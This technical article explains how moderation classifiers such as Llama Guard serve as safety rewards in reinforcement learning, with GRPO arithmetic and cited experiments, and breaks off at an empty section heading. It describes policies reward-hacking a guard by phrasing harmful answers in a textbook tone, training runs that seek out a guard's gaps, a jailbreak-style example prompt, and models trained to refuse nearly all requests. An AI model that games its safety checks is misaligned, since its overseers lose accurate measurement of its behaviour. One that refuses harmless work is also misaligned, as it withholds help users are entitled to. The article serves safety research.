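# Moderation classifiers such as Llama Guard as safety rewards in reinforcement learning

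## What are guard classifiers, and how do they come to serve as rewards?

A guard classifier, or guard, is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Companies that run chatbots use guards to check what users type, what the chatbot answers, or both, against a written list of harms such as violent crime, hate and self-harm. Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023. Google followed with ShieldGemma, the Allen Institute for AI with WildGuard, and Alibaba's Qwen team with Qwen3Guard.

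Guards have since also been used as rewards in reinforcement learning, a common way to train language models. This training needs a score for every answer the model produces, and a guard's verdict can supply it. A safe answer gets a reward and an unsafe one gets nothing. The Qwen team trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way in its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, did the same with WildGuard and with Jev, a commercial judge that returns only the probability of a fixed answer. The guard performs the same computation whether it is moderating or supplying rewards, but its mistakes have different consequences.

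### What a guard reads and returns

Before guard classifiers, developers had built moderation tools for posts on websites. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) lists three problems with reusing these tools: they did not separate what a user asks from what an assistant answers, each enforced one fixed policy, and outsiders could use them only through a paid interface. Llama Guard instead takes the whole moderation task as text. Its input contains a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, the conversation, and the format of the answer. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and adds a second line with the numbers of the violated categories if the answer is "unsafe".

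Inan and colleagues give an example in which a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant proposes stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the reply is unsafe because it falls under criminal planning. A guard therefore needs the prompt as context when it judges a response. The template in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* requires both the prompt and the response for that task, but requires leaving out the response when the guard checks the user's message.

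Developers can edit Llama Guard's list of harms, so the same sentence can be unsafe under one list and safe under another. In some training examples, Inan and colleagues deleted every category that the text violated and changed the label to "safe", so that the model would learn to judge text only by the list it was given.

The one-word label hides a finer number. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words), and before writing each one it computes a probability for every token it could write next. Llama Guard's first token is the verdict, so the probability of "unsafe" at that position works as a score between 0 and 1, which a developer can cut at any threshold. Google's guard answers "Yes" or "No" to the question whether a text violates a policy, and *ShieldGemma* (2024) gives the conversion explicitly:

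$$\text{score} = \frac{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + \alpha}{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + e^{LL(\text{No})/T} + 2\alpha}$$

Here LL is the log of the probability the model gives to a token, and T and α are settings. With T = 1 and α = 0, the values Google used in its tests, the score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If the model gives 0.30 to "Yes" and 0.60 to "No", the score is one third. A larger α lowers the guard's apparent confidence by moving every score closer to one half.

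Anyone who has WildGuard's weights can read its token probabilities, although *ShieldGemma* criticises it for offering only a binary output. Lee and colleagues used WildGuard's probability as a reward. This is harder with guards that reason before they answer, because each verdict takes longer and the probability of the label depends on the particular reasoning the guard generated. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, trained guards of this kind on about 127,000 examples to which GPT-4o had added written reasoning steps.

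### Five guards compared

The guards that recur in research on safety rewards differ more than their shared purpose suggests. The details for Llama Guard 3 come from Meta's model card, which Microsoft's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* page reproduces. The details for Llama Guard 4 come from Meta and from NVIDIA, which hosts the model. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) documents the fifth guard.

| Guard | Parameters | Training data | Harm categories | Output |
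|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | The original Llama Guard's English data, plus human and synthetic examples for other languages and tool use | 14 | Safe or unsafe, with categories |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion; reads images too | A blend of data from two Llama Guard 3 models, plus additions; about three text-only examples to one with images | The same 14 | Safe or unsafe, with categories |
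| WildGuard | 7 billion | 86,759 items, mostly synthetic | 13 | Prompt harm, response harm, refusal; no category |
| ShieldGemma | 2, 9 or 27 billion | 10,500 examples, mostly synthetic | 6, one per query | Yes or No |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | Over 1.19 million human-annotated and synthetic samples | 8 for responses, plus jailbreaks for prompts | Safe, controversial or unsafe; category; refusal |

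Meta also offers Llama Guard 3 in a 1-billion-parameter version and an 11-billion-parameter version that reads images. The Qwen team makes a second variant of its guard that labels each token as a chatbot writes it. The team used the variant in the table, which judges finished text, as a reward.

Guards define "safe" differently. Meta's default list forbids specialised medical, legal or financial advice. ShieldGemma has no such category but has one for profanity. Qwen3Guard covers copyright violations and false claims about governments and historical events. Under the original Llama Guard's rules, when a user hints at an intent to self-harm, any reply that lacks links to health resources counts as a violation, "even if entirely supportive". A guard used as a filter may occasionally block an answer because of an unusual category, but one used as a reward trains the model to follow that category.

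Developers who use a guard classifier as a reward also adopt the judgments of whoever labelled its data. Meta's in-house red team, which normally attacks models to find weaknesses, labelled the 13,997 prompts and responses used for the first Llama Guard. Three human raters voted on each ShieldGemma example. For WildGuard, Rao and colleagues had GPT-4 label most of the responses, then compared 500 of its labels with human votes; the two agreed on response harm for 82% of items. For Qwen3Guard, the Qwen team had several of its own models vote, with a small set of human labels as a guide. A reward from WildGuard or Qwen3Guard therefore reproduces, to a fair extent, the judgments of older general-purpose language models in a form that takes little compute to run.

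The refusal label is the most important output for training, and only WildGuard and Qwen3Guard provide it. Rao and colleagues explain the need for it with the question "How to kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a computer program. An assistant can answer the question, or it can decline by saying that it does not give instructions for violence. Both replies are harmless, so a guard that measures only harm gives them the same label, even though the second is an over-refusal, meaning a refusal of a harmless request. Earlier evaluations sometimes treated a "safe" label as a sign of refusal, which works tolerably on harmful prompts but fails on harmless ones.

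### Sample, score, reinforce

Reinforcement learning trains a model, called the policy, using scores instead of correct answers to copy. In each training step, the policy writes several responses, called rollouts, to each prompt in a batch, choosing words with some randomness so that the responses differ. A scoring procedure gives each rollout a number, the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights slightly to make high-scoring rollouts more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The adjusted policy writes the rollouts in the next step.

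Lee and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of 32 prompts per step for 300 steps, or 76,800 rollouts in one training run. They used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common algorithm that rewards a response for scoring above the average of its group of eight.

In mathematics and programming, a simple rule can produce the score by comparing the final number with the known answer or running the code against tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model largely on such rules. Safety has no answer key, so the older solution is to pay people to compare pairs of responses and to train a separate reward model to predict their preferences. Lee and colleagues describe a steady move away from human labels towards automated judges.

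Reasoning models complicate scoring because they produce two texts. DeepSeek-R1 first writes a reasoning trace, which is enclosed in tags and can run to thousands of tokens, and then a final answer. The trace may contain dangerous details that the answer omits, so developers must decide which text to score. DeepSeek's helpfulness score covers only the final answer, to limit interference with the reasoning, while its safety score covers both the trace and the answer. The Qwen team's simplest reward also requires its guard to label both parts safe. Of the five guards above, only Qwen3Guard's documentation describes training on traces. Its training data include output from DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen team's own reasoning models.

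### Why developers use a ready-made guard

DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with model-written responses, had the responses annotated as safe or unsafe under its own guidelines, and trained its own safety reward model to distinguish the two. This model was trained pointwise, meaning that it scores one response at a time. DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model was trained on 66,000 pairs, each with a better and a worse response. During the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1, each general query (one outside mathematics, code and logic) belonged to either the safety set or the helpfulness set, and the matching model scored the response.

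DeepSeek's safety reward model is, like the guards, a classifier of safe and unsafe text. Its training set of 106,000 examples is within the guards' range, at ten times the size of ShieldGemma's but less than a tenth of Qwen3Guard's. It differs in how closely it fits DeepSeek's needs, because the company chose the guidelines and designed the model from the start to score reasoning traces as well as answers. A team that downloads a guard gets someone else's guidelines and, in most cases, a model designed to judge ordinary chatbot replies.

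The team avoids labelling, which is the slow and expensive part, and scoring costs very little. Lee and colleagues judged 4,324 responses with Jev for $0.14, and at that rate the 76,800 rollouts of one of their training runs would cost about $2.50. Among open guards, DeepInfra lists *Llama-Guard-4-12B* at $0.18 per million tokens, and Cloudflare lists *llama-guard-3-8b* at $0.484 per million input tokens. If the category list, prompt and response together take 1,000 tokens, a run of the same size would cost roughly $14 with the first and $37 with the second. Long reasoning traces could multiply those sums by ten or more, and ShieldGemma needs a separate query for each harm type. Even so, the guard is unlikely to be the main expense, and a team with its own hardware can avoid the fee, since Llama Guard 4 runs on a single graphics processor.

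Reinforcement learning needs one number per rollout, and a guard's label or probability can serve as that number. When a guard scores each harm separately, as ShieldGemma does, developers can use the highest score.

### Filtering a stream and scoring a learner

A guard used as a filter checks a model's prompts and responses without changing the model. Rao and colleagues tested WildGuard as a filter for Tulu 2, an open chat model, on 2,000 harmful prompts written to get around its safeguards. Whenever WildGuard detected harm in the prompt or the response, the system showed the user a polite refusal instead of the model's reply. The share of successful attacks fell from 79.8% to 2.4%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 0% to 0.4%. Because filtering left Tulu 2 as willing to answer harmful requests as before, attacks would keep getting past WildGuard at about the same rate on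 similar traffic, so a test on a fixed sample gives a fair forecast of the filter's performance.

That forecast fails once the guard's verdict becomes a reward. Suppose a policy can answer a harmful request either bluntly, which the guard catches, or in the tone of a textbook, which the guard passes. A filter blocks the blunt answers and lets the textbook ones through, but it doesn't change how often the policy produces each. In training, the blunt answer receives no reward and becomes rarer, while the textbook answer receives as much as a refusal. The reward doesn't discourage the textbook answer, and the policy may drift towards it. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. Lee and colleagues point out that tests on a fixed set of outputs cannot detect a failure that appears only under optimisation.

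Meta warns that carefully written attacks may get past Llama Guard when it is used as a filter. But an attacker has to look for gaps from outside, usually with little feedback, whereas a training run searches for them automatically, with tens of thousands of scored attempts. Training can also lead the policy to produce kinds of text that the guard's makers never sampled. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that they drew WildGuard's training responses from a finite set of models and may have missed some patterns.

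False alarms also have a different effect when the classifier serves as a reward. A filter that wrongly blocks an answer about medication annoys one user, but a reward that repeatedly marks such answers as unsafe trains the policy to stop giving them. Refusing is the easiest way for the policy to produce a reply that a guard will almost always pass. The Qwen team warns that a policy trained only for safety may learn to refuse everything.

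Policies can still exploit a purpose-built judge. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for mathematics and code because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. In the final stage of training DeepSeek-R1, it used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, after finding that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

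## How does a safe/unsafe verdict become a training signal?

Because GRPO compares each response's reward with its group's average, the effect of a "safe" verdict depends on the rest of the group. If the classifier gives every response in the group the same label, the safety reward provides no training signal for that prompt.

### From eight verdicts to eight advantages

With a binary reward, a safe response earns 1 and an unsafe one 0. GRPO converts each reward in a group of G responses into an advantage:

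$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response i, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of responses with a negative one.

Suppose the guard passes six responses out of eight. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each safe response gets 0.25 / 0.43 = +0.58, and each unsafe one gets −0.75 / 0.43 = −1.73. The same calculation gives the other cases:

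| Safe responses out of 8 | Standard deviation | Advantage of each safe response | Advantage of each unsafe response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 | none in group |
| 7 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 6 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 0 | 0 | none in group | 0 |

The rarer outcome always gets the advantage that is larger in magnitude. A single unsafe response among seven safe ones gets an advantage of −2.65, and a single refusal among seven harmful answers gets +2.65.

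Every token in a response receives that response's advantage, which is imprecise for reasoning models. If a guard flags one sentence in a trace of several thousand tokens, the harmless steps around it get the same negative advantage as the sentence. Only comparison over many responses can distinguish the harmless steps from the flagged sentence.

How far one group moves the policy also has an exact answer. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with binary rewards the update from a mixed group is

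$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_{\text{safe}} - \bar{s}_{\text{unsafe}}), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where k is the number of safe responses. Each $\bar{s}$ is the average change to the weights that would make responses of that kind more probable. The update therefore points away from the unsafe responses and towards the safe ones, with a strength equal to the standard deviation of the verdicts. An even split gives a strength of 0.50, a seven-to-one split gives 0.33, and a unanimous group gives zero. Bay and Yearick write about right and wrong answers in mathematics, but the proof needs only a reward with two values. It covers the first update on fresh responses and sets aside the limits that GRPO places on the size of a step.

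Dividing by σ gives more weight to prompts on which harm is rare, which is probably what a safety team wants late in training. Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean but skips the division, has a strength of σ² instead of σ. A group split seven to one then has 44% of the strength of an even split, compared with 66% under ordinary GRPO.

### How often the verdicts disagree

Let p be the chance that the policy's response to a given prompt is safe. The policy samples its G responses independently, so all of them are safe with probability $p^G$ and all are unsafe with probability $(1-p)^G$. In every other case the group is mixed:

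$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

A group of eight responses is mixed, with some safe and some unsafe, 99% of the time when the probability p of a safe response is 0.5, 34% of the time when p = 0.95, and 8% of the time when p = 0.99. The formula is symmetric, so a group is also mixed 8% of the time when p = 0.01. At either of these extremes, a group of 16 is mixed 15% of the time and a group of 64 is mixed 47% of the time, though the larger group requires eight times as many samples as a group of eight.

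Groups that are not mixed are zero-signal groups. Their share depends on how p varies across prompts. Bay and Yearick calculated this share for Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. At a group size of eight, 44% of the groups would carry no signal. At 64 the share is still 17%, partly because the model solved 11.2% of the problems either always or never, which give no signal at any group size. When Bay and Yearick drew groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts, 43% were zero-signal, so the formula describes real samples well.

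The share also tends to grow during training. In Bay and Yearick's simulation with 6,000 prompts, it rose towards one as the policy mastered more of them. The simulated policy had only one adjustable number per prompt, so the result confirms the arithmetic but provides little evidence about language models.

In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured a share of 28 to 45% during actual training on mathematics, with models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Runs with a high share early on tended to finish with lower accuracy. This correlation is limited evidence that a high share harms training, because the 245 configurations differed in problem difficulty and model size, and giving a weak model harder problems would raise the share and lower the accuracy anyway.

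### Eight safe responses and eight unsafe ones

If all eight rewards are 1, or all eight are 0, each reward equals the mean, so subtracting the mean leaves GRPO with eight zeros. Even though the guard has judged every response correctly, the subtraction removes the only information that distinguishes a prompt the policy handles well from one it handles badly.

When every response in a group is safe, the lack of a training signal matters little. At p = 0.99, the policy rarely produces an unsafe response, and when it does, the other seven are almost certainly safe, so the unsafe one gets an advantage of −2.65. But at p = 0.01, a typical group contains eight unsafe responses, and none of them is penalized.

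Ordinary monitoring can miss this because loss and accuracy curves look stable even when the updates have stopped having any effect, as He and colleagues note. TRL, the open-source training library that Lee and colleagues used, does log the share of groups whose rewards have zero standard deviation, according to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation. That figure combines all-safe and all-unsafe groups, so a developer has to split it by average reward to learn which problem the run has.

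In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the case where every response in a group is unsafe. They trained reasoning models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families with ordinary GRPO, using harmful prompts and binary safety rewards. Half of the eight-response groups were entirely unsafe. Like He and colleagues, they call the resulting loss of signal "advantage collapse". On difficult prompts, they also found that the rate of unsafe responses stayed high while those responses grew more varied in meaning, which they call "unsafe diversification".

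Their explanation involves two terms that developers often add to the GRPO objective. A KL penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference model, usually the policy as it was before training. An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading its probability over more responses. When all the advantages are zero, only these two terms still act on the prompt. Chen and colleagues assume that every response within the policy's reach is unsafe, and prove that the best policy under the remaining terms is

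$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lambda_{\text{KL}}}{\lambda_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_H}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and the two λs are the weights of the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. Chen and colleagues set both to 1.0, which makes α one half. Each probability is then replaced by its square root and rescaled. If the reference model gave one harmful answer 90% of the time and another 10%, the new shares would be 75% and 25%. The rarer harmful answer becomes more common, and no safe answer appears.

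The theorem depends on the entropy bonus. Without it, α equals 1 and the policy stays at the reference distribution. Hugging Face lists no entropy bonus among its trainer's settings and sets the KL penalty to zero by default, so with these settings a uniform group does not move the policy. Unsafe diversification is therefore a risk of one common GRPO configuration, and developers who leave out the bonus may never see it.

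It is also unclear how much the experiment reveals about guards in particular, because Chen and colleagues do not specify, in the main text or the appendices, what produced the binary rewards. Their proposed method, Beacon, uses ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, a general reward model that scores safety, utility and honesty on continuous scales. They use Llama Guard 3 only to evaluate the finished models. The arithmetic of uniform groups holds for any binary reward, but the figure of one half is specific to the experiment's prompts, starting models and unnamed judge.

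*CHASE* (2026), a study of safety training against adversarially rewritten prompts, also found that the policy's responses to a prompt were too alike for GRPO to learn much from them. Even so, the trained policy refused 48% of one set of rewritten prompts, up from 0% before training. Evidently, a few groups that mix safe and unsafe responses can shift behaviour a good deal, because the policy uses the same weights for every prompt and what it learns from one carries over to others.

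### Recovering a signal from uniform groups

The simplest remedy is to drop groups whose responses all received the same verdict and spend the computation elsewhere. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes applying such a filter before training. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, filters during training by sampling more prompts until the batch contains only mixed groups. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, DAPO's method learned fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. Filtering is awkward for safety work because it removes the prompts that the policy always answers harmfully as well as those it always answers safely.

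Another remedy compares each reward with a fixed number instead of the group mean. A safe response then gets +1 and an unsafe one −1, regardless of the other responses. In tests with right-or-wrong answers and small groups, *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports 73.8% accuracy for this rule, compared with about 28% for Dr. GRPO, which was barely above the untrained model. The gap is unusually large because 57.5% of the prompts had no chance of a correct answer at the start. He et al. get a similar effect by adding imaginary reward values to groups whose rewards are all the same, so that the real rewards differ from the mean. Their accuracy on mathematics rose by 4 to 6 points.

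Both remedies make the policy less likely to repeat an all-unsafe group, but neither gives it an example of what to write instead, and this seems to matter. Chen and colleagues tried three existing fixes for advantage collapse on Qwen3-8B. The average safety error, which combines harmful responses with over-refusal, was between 16.1% and 16.5%, compared with 15.5% for plain GRPO. Adding safe reference responses for the policy to imitate, on top of a filter that kept only high-contrast responses, reduced the error from 5.2% to 2.4% and raised the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 24% to 50%. Similarly, *CHASE* sampled many responses with high randomness, kept the best refusals, and trained the policy to copy them.

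### Rewarding with the probability

A developer can also keep GRPO and change only the reward. Lee and colleagues set the reward to one minus the probability that the judge assigns to "harmful". Two responses labeled safe can then get different rewards, such as 0.99 and 0.97, so a group of eight responses with identical labels may still provide a training signal.

Lee and colleagues measured how much this helps. Over each full 300-step run, they counted the groups for harmful prompts in which all eight rewards were identical. Each cell below gives the results of the two runs for that condition.

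| Reward on harmful prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, cut to 0 or 1 at probability 0.5 | 92%, 92% | not run |
| Yes-or-no verdict from GPT-4o mini | 88%, 87% | 85%, 86% |
| Jev's probability | 75%, 70% | 40%, 40% |
| WildGuard's probability | 72%, 74% | not run |

Harmful prompts made up 40% of the training pool, or about 3,840 groups per run. On Llama, about 300 of these groups therefore carried a signal under the binary reward, and about 1,000 under the probability reward. Each run used a prompt at most once, so a prompt with a uniform group could not produce a signal later in the run.

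The 92% share of uniform groups is higher than the amount of harm in those runs would suggest. In the early and late parts of the two binary runs, Qwen3Guard, used only for measurement, labelled 12% to 20% of responses to harmful prompts as unsafe. If every prompt were equally likely to get an unsafe response, the formula above would give uniform verdicts in only 17% to 36% of groups. Either the harm was concentrated in prompts that the policy nearly always answered harmfully, or Jev passed many responses that Qwen3Guard flagged. The published shares do not separate all-safe groups from all-unsafe ones, so they do not show which explanation is correct.

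It is also surprising that a probability reward leaves 70 to 75% of the groups on Llama without a signal, since eight probabilities should rarely be exactly equal. A likely reason is that Llama often refuses in the same few words, so that the judge scores the same text several times. Rounding in the judge's output would add to the ties. Qwen2.5-7B had far fewer of them under the same kind of reward, which suggests that the policy's habits matter as much as the judge. (The Qwen runs used a slightly newer version of Jev.)

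### What normalization does to small differences

The drawback of the additional signal is that small differences in harm probability can produce large differences in advantage. Jev might give seven responses in a group a harm probability of 0.01 and the eighth 0.03, though a person would call all eight safe. The rewards are then 0.99 seven times and 0.97 once, with a mean of 0.9875 and a standard deviation of 0.0066. The advantages are +0.38 for the seven and −2.65 for the eighth, the same as if the guard had labeled seven responses safe and one unsafe. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, so a gap of 0.02 has the same effect as a gap of 1.

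The same score can also be penalized in one group and rewarded in another. A response with a harm probability of 0.10 gets −2.65 if the other seven have 0.01. If a blatantly harmful response at 0.95 replaces one of those seven, the response at 0.10 gets +0.13, because its reward is now above the group's lowered average. A probability reward preserves the order of responses within a group, but it does not give the policy a measure of how safe any of them is.

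Using the probability as the reward can help or harm when every response in a group is unsafe. If seven responses have a harm probability of 0.99 and one has 0.80, the binary reward gives no direction, while the probability reward pushes the policy towards the less flagrant response. That might be a first step to safety, but the reinforced response is still harmful, and Chen and colleagues warn that relative rewards can favour unsafe responses in this way.

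Several studies outside safety describe how normalizing rewards can amplify noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats a reward as the true quality of a response plus random noise. When responses are close in quality, dividing by the standard deviation of their rewards inflates the noise to the size of a real difference. Removing this division improved results in experiments with dense, noisy rewards, but made little difference with binary, error-free rewards in mathematics.

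*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) reports that in groups of eight containing both 0 and 1 rewards, the standard deviation lies between 0.33 and 0.50, so the scaling varies by a factor of at most 1.51. When the reward is instead an average of votes, a single vote out of 40 can have the same effect as all 40. One training run with averaged rewards on a small Llama model broke down after about 850 steps, although another on a Qwen model, with a length control, trained normally. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) reports that in mixed groups of up to 16 responses, binary rewards have a standard deviation of at least 0.24, while continuous rewards have no such minimum.

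The inflated differences in a safety run are useful if a judge score of 0.03 really indicates slightly more risk than 0.01. If the gap reflects only word choice, the differences are noise, and the policy learns to use whatever wording the judge scores as less risky.

### Are binary signals oversized?

Lee and colleagues argue that binary rewards leave most groups without a signal and "give the rest an oversized one". As evidence, they report that in the first 50 steps on Llama, the raw rewards in groups with a signal had a standard deviation of about 0.41 under the binary rewards and 0.06 under the probability reward.

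But GRPO divides by precisely that number, and the appendix of their study confirms that these runs used group-normalized rewards. He and colleagues prove what follows for the size of the advantages:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i^2 = \frac{G\sigma^2}{(\sigma+\epsilon)^2}$$

If ε is 0.0001, the sum for a group of eight is 7.996 at a standard deviation of 0.41 and 7.973 at 0.06, a difference of about 0.3%. Hugging Face likewise describes the default as scaling every group to unit variance, and notes that updates depend on the raw size of the rewards only when a developer switches this off. In the runs that Lee and colleagues report, "oversized" therefore describes the rewards before normalization, not the advantages that trained the policy. If anything, normalization magnifies differences more when the standard deviation is small, by about 17 times at 0.06 compared with 2.4 times at 0.41.

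A weaker version of the claim could still be true, because Lee and colleagues trained with AdamW. This optimizer scales each step according to the recent size of the gradients, so a rare signal could move the weights further than one that is always present. The other prompts in each batch would dampen this effect because they kept supplying signals of their own. Determining how large the effect was would require measured update sizes, since reward spreads alone are not enough.

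The sparsity, on the other hand, is well documented and may have changed the balance of the training. Lee and colleagues made the reward binary only on harmful prompts. On harmless and borderline prompts, which made up 60% of the pool, the policy still earned a graded reward for not refusing. Because 92% of the harmful-prompt groups contributed nothing, the reward for not refusing probably accounted for a larger part of each update than under the probability reward. Even if no single group had an unusually strong effect, this could help explain why harmful responses that the judge confidently passed became more common in the binary runs.

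## Why does a model rewarded only for safe verdicts learn to refuse?

A reward that depends only on safe verdicts gives a refusal the maximum score. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" contains nothing for a guard to flag, and a model can use it to answer any request. When the Qwen team trained a 4-billion-parameter model on such a reward, the model refused about 95% of test requests.

### One reply that fits every request

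Guards learn from examples in which refusals are almost always labelled safe. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) audited two sets of guard training data in *When Refusal Looks Safe*. WildGuardMix, the dataset built for WildGuard, contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled "unharmful". In GR-Train, the data behind GuardReasoner, only 114 of 19,750 refusals (0.6%) are labelled "harmful". Most of these labels are surely correct, since a plain refusal does no harm. But a policy trained on the resulting verdicts can get the reward on nearly every prompt by refusing.

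Rewarding only safe verdicts also gives the model no incentive to choose a better reply over another safe one. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, point out that many harmless responses can earn a high safety reward. If a user asks how to make a Molotov cocktail, the model could refuse, write "Cocktails are sweet", or write nothing. They suggest that refusing everything suspicious may be easier to learn than giving a specific answer to each prompt.

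The arithmetic of GRPO shows how equal rewards can still favour refusals. Suppose the policy samples eight responses to a borderline request. Three are refusals, and the guard passes them all. The other five try to help within limits, and the guard passes three and flags two. As in the earlier example with six safe responses, the advantages are +0.58 for a safe response and −1.73 for a flagged one. The refusals therefore average +0.58, while the attempts to help average

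$$\frac{3 \times 0.58 - 2 \times 1.73}{5} \approx -0.35$$

The model becomes less likely to try to help in general, even though three of the five attempts earned the same reward as a refusal. This happens whenever the guard flags attempts to help more often than it flags refusals.

Once the policy refuses all eight times, every response in the group earns the same reward, so the group provides no training signal and the reward never moves the policy back towards answering. Harmless requests have this problem from the start, because the guard marks both refusals and good answers as safe. Adding harmless prompts to the training set would therefore do little good unless the reward also distinguished answering from refusing. A more accurate guard would not help either, since every verdict in this example could be correct.

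Refusing is also easier to learn because chat models already do it in stock phrases, and GRPO can only reinforce responses that the policy already produces. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, collected Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to 1,000 harmful instructions and found that half began with "I cannot provide information". For ordinary instructions, the most common opening accounted for about 1% of responses.

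Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama-3-8B model to imitate one of three kinds of reply to harmful prompts: a fixed refusal, a fixed sentence on an unrelated subject, or safe answers written for each prompt. Within about 100 steps, the model reproduced either fixed sentence almost perfectly, even on harmful prompts outside its training data. It matched the prompt-specific answers much less closely. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the study measured word overlap with the target text, and a good specific answer can be worded in many ways. The training also involved no reward. Still, the result suggests that a model learns a stock refusal as quickly as any other fixed sentence, without having to learn much about the requests.

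Mathematical guarantees of safety can also rely on the option to refuse. In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) train an attacker model and a defender model against each other, and prove that the defender gives only safe responses at the game's equilibrium. The proof assumes that every prompt has a refusal or other fallback that scores at least zero. If the reward measured only harm, a defender that refused everything would satisfy the guarantee. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a study of defences for multi-turn conversations, describes a policy that always refuses as a "degenerate optimum".

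### Training Qwen3-4B on the guard alone

The clearest test of a reward without any credit for help is in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. The Qwen team trained Qwen3-4B, which can either answer directly (non-thinking mode) or write a reasoning trace first (thinking mode). The reward for a prompt x, a trace t and an answer y was

$$r(x,t,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the guard labels both } t \text{ and } y \text{ Safe} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

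The guard was the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, and its middle label, Controversial, counted as not safe. The training algorithm was GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization), a relative of GRPO. *HISPO* (2026) explains that GSPO limits the change in probability of each whole response instead of each token.

All the training prompts were harmful, so the policy was never trained on a request it should have answered in full. The prompts came from WildJailbreak, which contains both plain harmful requests and adversarial ones that hide the request behind a story or another pretext. One adversarial prompt asks how someone might make a grandmother's fall down the stairs look accidental, supposedly for a thriller. The Qwen team applied its filter for uniform groups to eight responses per prompt in each mode, which left 13,700 samples for thinking mode and 6,700 for non-thinking mode.

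The team tested the policy on WildJailbreak's evaluation set of 2,000 harmful and 210 benign prompts. To avoid grading the policy with the guard used to train it, they measured safety with two other judges, WildGuard and Qwen3-235B, a much larger general-purpose model. WildGuard also identified the refusals. The table gives all results in percent, including those for a second reward, the hybrid, which also accounts for helpfulness.

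| | Non-thinking: before | Guard-only | Hybrid | Thinking: before | Guard-only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, by Qwen3-235B | 47.5 | 99.7 | 86.5 | 43.8 | 99.7 | 83.4 |
| Safe, by WildGuard | 64.7 | 100.0 | 98.1 | 59.0 | 100.0 | 97.4 |
| Refusals | 12.9 | 96.6 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 95.2 | 6.2 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (open-ended requests) | 9.5 | 8.5 | 10.7 | 13.7 | 11.7 | 16.6 |
| AIME25 (mathematics) | 19.1 | 19.5 | 18.2 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 63.5 |
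| LiveCodeBench-v6 (programming) | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.7 | 48.4 | 46.7 | 47.5 |
| GPQA (knowledge) | 41.7 | 42.0 | 40.8 | 55.9 | 53.1 | 51.2 |

The guard-only reward made the model almost perfectly safe according to both judges, almost entirely by teaching it to refuse. Refusals also replaced many answers that were already safe. Before training, Qwen3-235B rated 47.5% of the non-thinking responses safe, while only 12.9% were refusals. If both figures cover the same prompts, at least 35% of the responses were safe without refusing. After training, at most 3% were. In thinking mode, the share fell from at least 37% to at most 5%. The GRPO example predicts this drop, although some of these answers may have missed the reward because Qwen3Guard labelled them Controversial.

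Other abilities changed much less. The win rate on ArenaHard-v2, judged by GPT-4.1, fell by one point in non-thinking mode and two points in thinking mode. Mathematics scores rose slightly in both modes, and programming scores fell slightly. The knowledge score barely changed in non-thinking mode but dropped 2.8 points in thinking mode. The Qwen team considers the effect on mathematics, programming and knowledge unnoticeable, but gives no margins of error, so it is hard to tell whether the 2.8-point drop is noise.

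These scores show that the model does not refuse everything, because it would then score zero in mathematics. It must have learned to refuse only certain kinds of request, but the benchmarks cannot show whether those include harmless requests that resemble the training prompts.

### Which refusals were mistakes?

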